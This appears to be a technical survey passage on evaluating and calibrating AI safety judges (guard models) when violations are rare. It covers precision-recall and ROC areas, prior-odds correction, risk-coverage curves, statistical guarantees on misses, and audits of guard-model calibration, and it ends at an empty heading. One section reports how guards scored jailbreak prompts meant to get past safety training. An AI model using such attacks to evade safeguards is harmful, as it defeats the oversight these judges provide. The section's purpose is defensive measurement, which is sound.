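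A judge that scores at random has an expected average precision equal to the base rate. For this reason, *CODE-II* (2025), which presents a dataset of heart recordings, divides average precision by the base rate. It calls an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.60 strong for a diagnosis with 5% prevalence, because that is 12 times the random level. This ratio is a useful reference point, but it still depends on the base rate. For the original judge, it rises from 1.5 to 27 when only the base rate changes.

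Both areas depend only on the order of the scores, so the recalibrated judge has the same two areas as the original. A judge that scored the groups 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 would also have the same areas. Neither area therefore shows whether 85% of the cases scored 0.85 are violations. The areas do show the weakness of the constant judge, which has a perfect expected calibration error but a ROC area of only 0.5 and an average precision of 0.01. Recalibration can change the areas slightly if it gives two groups the same score, as isotonic regression sometimes does.

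### Which area should select a judge?

Many researchers prefer the precision-recall area when one class is rare. The usual reason, given in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), is that the false-alarm rate divides by all the negatives, so it can stay low even when there are many false alarms. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which cites a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier, adds that a large improvement on the rare class may hardly change the ROC area.

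Suppose the judge in the example gave the middle and high groups the same score. A team could then no longer pick out the 100 responses most likely to be violations. The ROC area would fall only from 0.741 to 0.737, but average precision would fall by half, from 0.18 to 0.09.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is the wrong reason for this preference. They write the two areas in a common form:

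$$\text{ROC area} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{PR area} = 1 - (1-b)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{f(t)}{g(t)}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the score of a randomly chosen violation, $f(t)$ is the share of compliant responses that score above it, and $g(t)$ is the share of all responses that do. Apart from the base rate, which is the same for every judge on a given dataset, the areas differ only in the division by $g(t)$. This division gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking, where the judge flags few responses.

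Suppose the judge swaps a violation with the compliant response ranked just above it. In the example, this raises the ROC area by 1/990,000 wherever it occurs, because there are 990,000 pairs of a violation and a compliant response. The gain in average precision, however, depends on where the swap occurs. If the violation moves from 51st to 50th place, and 20 of the top 51 responses are violations, average precision rises by $(20/50 - 20/51)/100$, or about 0.00008. For a swap around 5,000th place, with 75 violations ranked at or above that point, the gain is about 1/2,600 as large.

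The higher swap adds more to the precision-recall area when precision falls from each violation to the next down the list, and most useful judges come close to that. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that the higher swap always adds more, but this isn't true of every ranking. Suppose that only the 11th and 13th of the first 13 responses are violations. Moving the second violation up one place then adds more than moving the first ($2/12 - 2/13$ against $1/10 - 1/11$).

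A further proof shows that when two groups have different base rates, if one group's rate is low enough and the model is calibrated on that group, the correction that most improves the precision-recall area will almost certainly lie entirely within the other group. McDermott and colleagues tested this on artificial data with base rates of 5% and 1%. Starting from a ranking with a ROC area of 0.85, they repeatedly made whichever change most improved the chosen measure, either precision-recall area or ROC area. Choosing by precision-recall area favoured the 5% group, and in a version that reshuffled all the scores at random, the ranking within the 1% group got worse. Choosing by ROC area improved both groups about equally.

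On four real datasets, the results were mixed when the groups had similar base rates, and the bias grew as the rates moved apart. The experiments tested fairness between groups, so they don't show that the ROC area selects better judges for a single rule. They do give a reason not to pool a common rule with a rare one, since a precision-recall area computed over both would rise mostly through improvement on the common rule.

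McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed the area under the precision-recall curve is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The source cited most often recommends looking at the precision-recall curve, which is different from ranking models by the area under it.

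They recommend using the precision-recall area when false positives are expensive and only the top of the ranking matters, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. This fits a team that can review only a few responses, but a team that reads exactly 300 a day can use a more direct measure: the share of the top 300 that are violations, which is 16.7% for the original judge.

They recommend the ROC area when nobody knows yet how people will use the model, and when misses are much worse than false alarms. The second recommendation fits a safety judge less well. About 0.73 of the original judge's ROC area of 0.74 comes from false-alarm rates above 2.5%, where the judge can only flag responses from the low group at random. A team would have to consider a miss nearly 200 times as bad as a false alarm before it flagged that group. Recall at the highest false-alarm rate the team can accept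 is more useful. At a limit of 2.5%, recall is 0.50.

### Balanced accuracy for comparing models

Collot and colleagues argue that developers should choose a judge by its balanced accuracy when they count its flags to compare how often two models break a rule. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of compliant responses that the judge passes.

If a model's true violation rate is $x$, the judge will flag a share $y = rx + f(1-x)$ of its responses. When the true rates of two models differ by $\Delta x$, the flagged shares therefore differ by

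$$\Delta y = (r-f)\,\Delta x$$

The factor $r-f$, known as Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. A judge with a higher J shrinks the difference between models less, and J doesn't depend on the base rate of the labelled set.

In one example from Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of 1,000 labelled items are violations. Judge A has a recall of 0.76 and a precision of 0.32, while judge B has 0.57 and 0.41. B scores higher on accuracy and on F1 (which combines precision and recall), but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 0.81 to 0.75. They also simulated 100,000 choices between three judges that had to rank five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

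The models in that simulation broke the rule in 1% to 50% of their responses, and the judges' false-alarm rates could range from 0 to 1. When violations are rare and false-alarm rates are low, chance affects the comparison more than the simulation suggests, because false alarms make up much of the flag count and add noise that $r-f$ doesn't measure.

In the running example, the original judge's balanced accuracy is 0.70 with a cut-off of 0.5 and 0.74 with a cut-off of 0.1, so Collot and colleagues' advice would be to use the lower cut-off. But to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% level, the difference between a model that breaks the rule in 2% of its responses and one that breaks it in 1%, a developer would need about 12,000 responses from each model with the higher cut-off and about 22,000 with the lower one. Even in Collot and colleagues' own example, comparing models with violation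 rates near 1% would take about 11% more responses with judge A than with judge B.

They also assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model, though they acknowledge that this may fail if a judge favours responses from related models. Such a failure matters more when violations are rare. With the cut-off at 0.5, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 0.6% to 1.0% on one model would look the same as a doubling of its violations from 1% to 2%. Balanced accuracy is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing a judge to compare models that break a rule often. When violations are rare, the developer should choose the judge that needs the fewest responses to detect a difference, and check its false-alarm rate on each model separately.

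### Correcting a score for a new base rate

The same odds arithmetic applies to a single score. The high group contains 40% of all violations and 0.606% of all compliant responses, so a violation is 66 times as likely as a compliant response to fall in that group. Multiplying this likelihood ratio by the odds of a violation before scoring gives the odds that a response in the group is a violation. On a balanced set, those odds are 66 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. At a base rate of 1%, they are $66 \times 1/99$, or 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. The judge's score of 0.85 lies between these two probabilities.

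If a judge's scores are calibrated at base rate $b_0$ and the evaluator knows the new base rate $b_1$, the correction takes four steps:

1. Convert the score $s$ to odds, $s/(1-s)$.
2. Divide by the old prior odds, $b_0/(1-b_0)$, which leaves the likelihood ratio.
3. Multiply by the new prior odds, $b_1/(1-b_1)$.
4. Convert the resulting odds $o$ back to a probability, $o/(1+o)$.

A judge calibrated on the balanced set would score the three groups 0.339, 0.839 and 0.985. The prior odds fall from 1 to 1/99, so the correction divides each score's odds by 99. This gives 0.00515, 0.05 and 0.40, the same as the recalibrated judge's scores.

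Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, describe the version for models trained on undersampled data, where the developer keeps every positive but only a share $\pi_0$ of the negatives. If $\gamma$ is the model's probability on that data and $p$ is the corrected one, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} + \ln\pi_0$$

Balancing the example by undersampling would keep 100 of the 9,900 compliant responses, or 1/99 of them. This fraction gives the same correction as the four steps. The correction adds the same constant to the log-odds of every score, so it never changes the ranking of the scores.

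The correction, like calculating a Brier score at a new base rate, works only if the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Common ways of collecting data can break this assumption. When Chu and colleagues built their training data for Taiwan, they took the safe examples from prompts that automatic filters had rated as low in toxicity. Live traffic also contains harmless prompts that look toxic, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

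The scores also need to be calibrated at the old base rate, which may be unknown. If Chu and colleagues' model were calibrated on its training mix, where 7.18% of prompts were unsafe, but the live rate were 0.23%, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a 2.9% probability that a prompt is unsafe. A prompted general-purpose model has no such training mix to correct for.

No single old base rate explains the original judge's scores for all three groups. The high group's score would be correct at a base rate of 7.9%, the middle group's at 3.3% and the low group's at 0.97%. If an evaluator wrongly assumed that the judge was calibrated on a balanced set, the correction would lower the high group's score from 0.85 to 0.054, when the true rate is 0.40. The corrected scores would add up to about 6 violations instead of 100.

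### Training on balanced data

Developers often balance the training data so that a model doesn't ignore the rare class. They may discard negatives, copy positives, or use SMOTE, which creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones. A model trained this way learns the wrong base rate, so its probabilities for the rare class should be too high.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured this inflation on 3,369 patients with ovarian tumours, about 20% of them malignant. They fitted logistic regression models to the original training data and to three balanced versions, then tested all the models on patients with the original mix. The ROC area was between 0.79 and 0.80 for every model. To measure calibration, they calculated the constant that would have to be added to each model's log-odds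 to make its average prediction right. It was close to zero for models trained on the original data, and between −1.32 and −1.50 for those trained on balanced data.

The prior-odds formula predicts a shift of this size. Malignant tumours made up 19.2% of the training data, and moving from a balanced set to 19.2% changes the log-odds by −1.44. Most of the inflation therefore came from the changed base rate. Balancing raised the share of cancers caught at a cut-off of 0.5 from about 30% to around 70%, but lowering the cut-off on the original models to 0.192 had a similar effect and left their probabilities correct.

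Larger studies have found the same effect. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained clinical models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing lowered the ROC area by 0.002 to 0.01 on average and raised the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, review several more studies with the same result, including one of 1,566 models on four health databases. They also explain that developers may not have noticed the damage because none of the 71 empirical studies in their main collection reported any measure of calibration.

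The size of the effect depends on the balancing method. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, discarding negatives raised the average ECE across five datasets from 0.052 to 0.186, while SMOTE raised it only to 0.061. On the most imbalanced dataset, with 70 negatives for each positive, discarding negatives raised ECE from 0.008 to 0.395.

The study attributes most of that jump to the tiny training set of about 50 examples, because another model trained on a random sample of that size had an ECE of 0.397. But the second sample was balanced too, so the comparison can't show how much of the jump came from too little data and how much from the wrong base rate. A model that learned little from balanced data would give most items a score near 0.5, which alone would produce an ECE of more than 0.4 on data with 1.4% positives.

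The study also found that the prior-odds correction fixed calibration for models trained on fewer negatives but not for those trained with SMOTE, because SMOTE's interpolated positives differ from real ones, which changes the distribution of the positive class. Recalibrating on held-out data worked better, lowering the SMOTE models' average ECE from 0.061 to 0.021.

These results all come from models of tabular data, such as patient records. Intharah and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to deep networks, citing a study in which networks trained on imbalanced data were worse calibrated than those trained on balanced data. A guard model starts from a pretrained language model, so its scores may not reflect the training base rate as fully as those of logistic regression do. The formula gives reason to suspect that a guard model trained on balanced data produces inflated scores,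 but measuring the inflation requires live data.

### Why temperature scaling can't replace the correction

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant instead of adding a constant to them. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. This helps when a judge's scores are too far from 0.5 or too close to it on both sides, but a change in the base rate moves all the scores in the same direction.

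Using temperature scaling for that purpose can make the flags worse. The judge calibrated on the balanced set scores the three groups 0.339, 0.839 and 0.985. Fitting a temperature to the example's 10,000 responses by minimising log loss gives 0.29, because most responses are in the low group, whose score is far too high. This lowers the low group's score to 0.09 but raises the middle group's to 0.997 and the high group's to more than 0.999. Only 5% of the responses in the middle group and 40% in the high group are violations.

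The original judge needs both kinds of correction. The next table fits each of them to the same 10,000 responses by minimising log loss.

| Correction | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Temperature only | 0.006 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Added constant only | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Observed violation rate | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Temperature scaling changes almost nothing, because the low group's score was already right and that group outweighs the others. Adding a constant makes the scores sum to 100 violations, but the high group's score is still much too high. Together, the two corrections bring all three scores close to the observed rates.

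Fitting both amounts to Platt scaling with the log-odds as its input. Phelps and colleagues show that Platt scaling on the raw probabilities can't correct even a perfect model for undersampling, while the log-odds version can. When a model's errors follow a less regular pattern, they recommend fitting a flexible smooth curve to the log-odds instead. Any of these fits needs labelled responses from live traffic, whereas the prior-odds correction needs only the two base rates.

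## Can a risk-coverage curve hide missed violations?

In selective classification, a judge can abstain on some items and leave the verdict to a human reviewer. Coverage is the share of items the judge decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those items. Abstaining on doubtful cases usually lowers selective risk. But when violations are rare, selective risk can be very low even if the judge misses every violation among the items it decides.

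### Building the curve

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions. The function $f$ gives the verdict, and $g$ equals 1 if the system uses that verdict and 0 if it abstains. Coverage $\phi$ and selective risk are then

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(x)] \qquad\qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi}$$

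Here $\ell$ is the loss, usually 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a correct one, and $g$ is often a cut-off on confidence.

To draw the risk-coverage curve, an evaluator sorts the items by the judge's confidence, highest first, and accepts them one at a time. The selective risk at each step is the fraction of accepted items that the judge got wrong. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

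With a verdict threshold of 0.5, the original judge in the running example is most confident about the low group, at 0.995. The middle and high groups tie for the lowest confidence, at 0.85. Ties are broken at random in the figures below.

At full coverage, the judge misses 60 violations and raises 60 false alarms, for an error rate of 1.2%, which is worse than the 1% from passing everything. If the middle and high groups go to reviewers, coverage is 97% and the judge makes 50 errors in 9,700 verdicts, or 0.52%. The curve shows the error rate falling by more than half after 300 reviews, but all 50 remaining errors are missed violations. The judge passes every violation that isn't sent to reviewers, so half of all violations get through without anyone reading them.

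### Why the missed violations stay automatic

Sorting by confidence sends low-confidence verdicts to reviewers, but most of the violations the judge misses have high-confidence verdicts. The judge passed the 50 violations in the low group with the same confidence as the 9,650 compliant responses there, and it was less confident about the 40 violations it caught.

A flag would need a score of at least 0.995 to match the confidence of those passes. At a base rate of 1%, very few responses warrant a score that high, so flags tend to go to reviewers before passes do. At 97% coverage, the judge no longer flags anything on its own. Better calibration wouldn't help, because the low group's score is already almost exactly right.

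Guard models can also be much worse at catching violations than at passing compliant items. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran three guard models on 13 datasets and found average miss rates of 46% to 59%, with false-alarm rates of 6% to 10%.

A limit on selective risk may not require any review. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways to set the cut-off: fix the highest acceptable risk and maximise coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise risk. Suppose a team takes the first approach and accepts an error rate of 2%. If 1% of cases are violations, a judge that passes everything has an error rate of 1%, so it meets the limit at full coverage.

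The curve can also be flat where more review would catch more violations. If reviewers read 5,000 responses instead of 300, with the extra 4,700 drawn at random from the low group, they would find about 24 more violations. Selective risk would stay at 0.52%, because the numbers of errors and automatic verdicts would fall by the same proportion.

### Generalised risk

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose dividing the errors by all $N$ items instead of only the accepted ones:

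$$\text{generalised risk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\,g(x_i)$$

Generalized risk is the probability that a random item receives an automatic verdict and that the verdict is wrong. In the example, it falls from 0.50% to 0.26% when reviewers read 5,000 responses instead of 300. Traub and colleagues object to averaging selective risk over all cut-offs, as AURC does, but they still consider it suitable at a fixed cut-off, for example to tell a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong.

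The average gives too much weight to the most confident errors. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that AURC is an average loss in which each item has the weight

$$-\ln(1-G)$$

where $G$ is the share of items with confidence no higher than its own. With 10,000 items, the finite-sample version of this weight is about 9.8 for the most confident item and 0.69 for one halfway down the order. If the most confident verdict were wrong, that error alone would add almost 0.001 to AURC, nearly a fifth of the original judge's total of 0.0053.

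The area under the generalised risk curve (AUGRC) uses $G$ itself as the weight, so the most confident error counts about twice as much as one halfway down. Traub and colleagues also express AUGRC in terms of the classifier's accuracy $a$ and the probability $A$ that a correct verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-A)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Increasing either $a$ or $A$ while holding the other fixed always improves AUGRC, but it doesn't always improve AURC. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Traub and colleagues found that one method had higher accuracy and a better confidence ranking than another but a worse AURC. The more accurate method made 446 errors, and a handful of very confident ones caused most of the harm to its AURC. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Across six datasets and 13 ways of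 measuring confidence, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the three best methods on five of the datasets.

For the judges in the example, however, the switch changes little:

| Judge | AURC | AUGRC | Violations passed unseen, no review | Violations passed unseen, 3% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0053 | 0.0027 | 60 | 50 |
| Recalibrated | 0.0052 | 0.0026 | 100 | 50 |
| Constant | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 100 | 97 |

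The recalibrated judge does slightly better on both areas, although it never flags anything at this threshold. The original judge catches 40 violations without review, but it also raises 60 false alarms, and a false alarm counts as much as a missed violation.

AUGRC still counts a missed violation as one error among 10,000, so a miss can add at most 0.0001. The original judge's 50 most confident misses account for 96% of its AUGRC but add only 0.0026 on a scale that runs to 0.5. The result is easier to interpret next to that of the constant judge, which can't tell responses apart and has an AUGRC of 0.0050. The original judge's AUGRC is a little more than half that.

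Even that comparison doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. A second judge could differ from the original only among the 9,700 most confident verdicts, where it correctly flags all 50 violations but wrongly flags 50 compliant responses. It makes the same number of errors at the same confidence, so its AURC and AUGRC are unchanged. But without any review, it misses 10 violations while the original misses 60.

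### A separate curve for each true class

An evaluator can avoid this problem by tracking violations and compliant responses separately. For the original judge, sending the middle and high groups to review has very different effects on the two classes:

| | No review | Middle and high groups reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Violations with an automatic verdict | 100 | 50 |
| Violations missed | 60 | 50 |
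| Selective risk on violations | 60% | 100% |
| Compliant responses with an automatic verdict | 9,900 | 9,650 |
| Compliant responses wrongly flagged | 60 | 0 |
| Selective risk on compliant responses | 0.61% | 0% |

The selective risk on violations rises to 100%, even though review reduces the number of misses, because reviewers now decide the 40 violations that the judge had caught. Those 40 no longer count as correct automatic verdicts. If the misses are divided by all violations instead, the rate falls from 60% to 50%.

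The most useful plot for an operator puts the share of violations missed on the vertical axis and the share of responses sent to reviewers on the horizontal axis. The original judge's curve starts at 60%, falls to 50% when reviewers read 3% of responses, and then falls in a straight line to zero when they read everything. The constant judge's curve is a straight line from 100% to zero. A second curve should show the share of compliant responses wrongly flagged.

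Plotting the two curves together also shows what the reviewers contribute. In the middle group, they find 10 violations that would otherwise have passed. They find no violations in the high group that the judge hadn't already flagged, but they clear 60 compliant responses. If the only goal were to reduce misses, the team could block the high group automatically and read only the middle group.

A judge can also send one class to review more often than the other. Pugnana and colleagues included this imbalance among five criteria when they compared 18 methods on 44 datasets. In the example, half of the violations go to review but only 2.5% of the compliant responses do. If a bank's model abstained this unevenly on loan applicants, it might be treating one group unfairly. For a safety rule, a high review rate among violations is desirable, and the concern is that the other half of the violations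 go unreviewed.

### Weighting errors by cost

The evaluator can also put both kinds of error on one curve by counting a miss $c$ times as much as a false alarm. With $c = 100$, the AUGRC is 0.26 for the original judge and 0.004 for the imagined judge that catches the original's 50 most confident misses. Traub and colleagues designed AUGRC to work with losses other than a simple error count, and they warn that unequal losses may worsen AURC's overweighting of confident errors.

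The relative harm of missed violations and false alarms should also affect which responses go to review. By the original judge's scores, passing a low-group response has an expected loss equivalent to $0.005c$ false alarms, and flagging a high-group response has an expected loss of 0.15. The low group therefore appears more urgent to review once $c$ exceeds 30. By the observed violation rates, this happens only when $c$ exceeds about 116. Between these two values, the overstated score of 0.85 would send reviewers to the low group first when they should start with the high group, so calibration does matter for this kind of routing.

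Reviewers would have to read about 194 low-group responses to find one violation. If they always decide correctly, reading that group is worthwhile only when missing a violation is worse than doing 194 reviews. Some teams can't state such a ratio, and Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer the risk-coverage approach because meaningful values are often hard to set. But ordinary selective risk also assumes a ratio, since it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

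A different measure of confidence could also help. Faulkner and colleagues train separate models to predict whether a guard model's verdict is correct. Such a model might assign low confidence to a violation that the judge passed with high confidence, so the violation could reach a reviewer sooner.

### Evidence from rare diseases

Confidence can only choose among the verdicts a model has already given. If a model is right on a share $a$ of cases, and the system accepts a share $\phi$ of its answers, then

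$$\text{selective accuracy} \le \min\!\left(1, \frac{a}{\phi}\right)$$

The accepted answers can't include more correct ones than the model produced in total. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) use this known limit to test whether abstention can make rare-disease diagnoses reliable.

The study used 2,000 patient records drawn at random from a collection of 10,374. Each record listed a patient's symptoms and confirmed diagnosis. In 939 of them, the patient had an ultra-rare disease, which affects fewer than about 10 people in a million. The language models received the symptoms and returned a ranked list of five possible diseases, with a confidence for each. The table gives the share of cases in which the first suggestion was correct, and the highest accuracy that any confidence measure could reach on ultra-rare cases while accepting 10% of the answers.

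| System | Less-rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases | Limit at 10% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small language models | 7–41% | 0.7–4.6% | 7–46% |
| Five medical language models | 36–47% | 3.6–7.6% | 36–76% |
| DeepSeek-V4, three versions | 41–50% | 15.8–22.4% | 100% |
| Exomiser, a diagnostic tool | 21% | 13.3% | 100% |

None of the small models could reach 50% accuracy on a tenth of the ultra-rare cases, however good its confidence measure. Accuracy over all patients would have hidden this. The larger models reached that level, so the limit comes from the small models' low accuracy on the rare group, not from rarity itself.

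The original judge is 98.8% accurate over all responses, so at any coverage up to 98.8%, all of its automatic verdicts could be correct. On violations alone it is 40% accurate, so by the same calculation, if it decides half of them automatically, at most 80% of those verdicts can be correct. When it decides the half it is most confident about, none of the verdicts are correct.

Even when the limit allows a target, selecting by a given confidence measure may not reach it. Exomiser ranks genes by how well they match a patient's symptoms. Jiang and colleagues tested it on ultra-rare cases, where its accuracy was 13.3% overall and 29.0% on the 10% of cases with the largest gap between the two highest gene scores. Selecting 10% by the highest score instead failed because too many cases were tied, and accuracy ranged from 0% to 4.3% depending on how the ties were broken. A judge that states 99%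 confidence for most responses would have a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues also prove that, without labels, you can't tell from the scores which of two confidence measures will work better.

Certifying 80% accuracy at 10% coverage would take an estimated 26,600 ultra-rare cases. Calibration also failed to achieve the error rate it was meant to guarantee for diseases absent from the calibration data, so safety-rule judges may have the same problem with new kinds of violation.

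The comparison with safety judges is loose, because the models had to choose among thousands of diseases and ultra-rare cases made up almost half of the sample. Jiang and colleagues also cite research in which doctors missed more diagnoses when a model withheld its prediction than when they had no model, because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Moderators might likewise take the absence of a flag as a sign that there was no violation.

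### What a guarantee on overall error controls

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives a statistical guarantee for a judge that can abstain. The judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct, and the system accepts the verdict if the judge is confident enough. Otherwise, the judge searches the web and tries again, then abstains if it is still uncertain.

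The system sets the two confidence cut-offs on labelled examples. For each pair of cut-offs, it counts the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, then calculates a 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate. This bound is the highest error rate at which there would still be at least a 5% chance of seeing so few errors. Among the pairs whose bound is below the operator's limit, the system chooses the one with the highest coverage. The proof only covers cut-offs fixed in advance, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for searching through many pairs.

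The tests covered four judges, answers from two models, and 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. The average error rate stayed at or below the limit in every combination, for limits from 5% to 25%, but strict limits greatly reduced coverage. When Qwen3-14B judged answers from Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, an easier dataset, coverage was 78% at a 10% limit and 21% at a 5% limit. On the harder HotpotQA, coverage was 26% and 2% at the same limits.

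Badshah and colleagues control what they call the false discovery rate. That term usually means the share of positive findings that are false, which for a safety judge would be the share of flags that are wrong. They use it to mean the error rate among all accepted verdicts, both positive and negative. Geifman and El-Yaniv's earlier method controls the same quantity. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, it guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the true label would be missing from a model's five best guesses less than 2% of the time, at almost 60% coverage.

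These guarantees hold as stated, but they provide little information about rare violations. With all 10,000 labelled responses as calibration data, the original judge's upper bound at full coverage is about 1.4%, and the constant judge's is about 1.2%. Both meet the strictest limit that Badshah and colleagues tested, 5%, without sending anything to review, yet the constant judge misses every violation. With a limit of 1%, the original judge would have to abstain on the middle and high groups. Its upper bound would then be 0.65%, but half of the violations would still go undetected.

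If the error rate among accepted verdicts is at most $\alpha$, the accepted verdicts contain at most $\alpha\phi N$ misses. There are $bN$ violations at base rate $b$, so

$$\text{share of violations passed unseen} \le \frac{\alpha\,\phi}{b}$$

With $\alpha = 1\%$, $\phi = 97\%$ and $b = 1\%$, the guarantee allows the judge to miss 97% of violations. Limiting that share to 10% would require an $\alpha$ of about 0.1%, nearly 50 times stricter than the strictest limit tested. The pooled guarantee also depends on the base rate. If violations became twice as common but no harder to recognise, the error rate in the low group would rise from 0.52% to 1.04%, above the 1% limit, while the judge would still miss the same share of violations.

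### A guarantee for violations

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, directly guarantee a limit on the miss rate. Their judge blocks or allows each request without giving a score, so they adjust its system prompt instead of a cut-off. They test candidate prompts on labelled attacks and calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the share of attacks each prompt misses. Among the prompts whose bound is below the limit, they choose the one that allows the most harmless requests. If no prompt qualifies, the method returns none. In tests on four datasets, the chosen prompts' miss rates stayed within the limit on new data.

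For a judge that can abstain, the same calculation would count every violation the judge automatically passes as a miss. The original judge automatically passes 50 of 100 violations, so the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 59%. The overall bound of 0.65% comes from the same judge, cut-off and data.

The calculation requires a random sample of all violations, including those the judge passes with high confidence. If the team in the example labelled only the responses that go to review, it would find 50 violations, none of which had passed unseen, so it would estimate the share passed unseen at 0% when the true figure is 50%.

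The sampled violations must also resemble those in live traffic. A team that tries several cut-offs or prompts on one sample must correct for the number it tries. Jawad and colleagues divide the chance of failure the operator permits, for example 5%, by the number of candidate prompts.

A limit on misses also needs limits on false alarms and on the number of reviews, because a system can avoid all misses by flagging everything or sending everything to review. To let no more than 10% of violations pass unseen in the example, reviewers would have to read the middle and high groups and about 80% of the low group, or 8,060 of the 10,000 responses, even before any allowance for statistical uncertainty.

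## What have tests of real safety judges found?

Published tests have mostly found poor calibration, but nearly all of them use datasets in which violations are common. Their figures need converting before they apply to live traffic, where violations are rare, and the conversion can change which judge looks better.

### The first broad audit

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues published the first broad audit of calibration in guard models, covering nine models and twelve public benchmarks. They computed expected calibration error (ECE) on confidence, with 15 bins. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 0.144, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 0.114. Confidence tended to be too high. On one set of prompts, Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 0.9.

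These averages hide large differences between benchmarks. Llama-Guard's ECE was 0.090 on OpenAI's moderation set and 0.681 on HarmBench's prompts. The share of violations in each set explains much of this:

| Prompt benchmark | Share of violations | Violations Llama-Guard missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 28.9% | 0.090 |
| ToxicChat | 13% | 53.0% | 0.110 |
| XSTest | 44% | 17.0% | 0.205 |
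| WildGuardMix | 44% | 60.9% | 0.286 |
| Aegis | 65% | 39.9% | 0.296 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 13.0% | 0.326 |
| HarmBench | 100% | 49.8% | 0.681 |

ECE follows the share of violations much more closely than it follows the miss rate. Llama-Guard missed 53% of the violations in ToxicChat and 13% of those in SimpleSafetyTests, but its ECE was about three times as high on SimpleSafetyTests.

About 69% of the prompts in OpenAI's set are safe, and Llama-Guard correctly passed 92% of those, which kept the average gap small. HarmBench has no safe prompts, so flagging is always correct, and even a calibrated judge would appear poorly calibrated on it.

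At least 0.18 of Llama-Guard's 0.681 calibration error on HarmBench must come from correct flags made with too little confidence. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.498, because Llama-Guard was wrong on 49.8% of HarmBench, and in a bin where a judge is overconfident, the gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong verdicts.

A judge can have a high ECE even when the share of violations is low. HarmBench-Llama, a classifier built to check whether an attack on a chatbot succeeded, had an ECE of 0.525 on WildGuardMix's responses, of which 16.5% are violations. ECE can't exceed the average score plus the share of violations, so this judge's scores must have averaged at least 0.36.

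### Attacks, refusals and blank replies

Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. ECE averaged 0.540 on these prompts and 0.203 on the replies to them. The researchers suggest this is because the prompts differ more from the guards' training data than the replies do. Class balance may be another reason, since nearly all the attack prompts are presumably unsafe, while some of the replies will be refusals and therefore safe.

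All nine guards had an ECE that rounded to 0.000 when they classified GPT-4's replies to the attacks. Most of the attacks had failed, so the replies were mostly clear refusals that any guard could label safe with high confidence. This is the closest the audit comes to testing rare violations, but the scores are no evidence that the guards would have caught a harmful reply.

ECE also depended on which model wrote the replies. For Llama-Guard, it was 0.105 on the 69 replies from Llama2 and 0.494 on the 45 replies from Solar. Chance alone could produce an ECE of around 0.1 in groups that small, but not 0.494.

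One source of error is that judges react to the prompt as well as the reply they are rating. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced every reply with a single space. Three versions of Llama-Guard gave "safe" an average probability of 62–63% after the safe prompts and 16–29% after the unsafe ones. A blank reply can't break a rule, so the difference must come from the prompts. If a chatbot refuses most unsafe requests, a judge with this bias could rate many harmless refusals as likely violations.

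### Temperature, contextual and batch calibration

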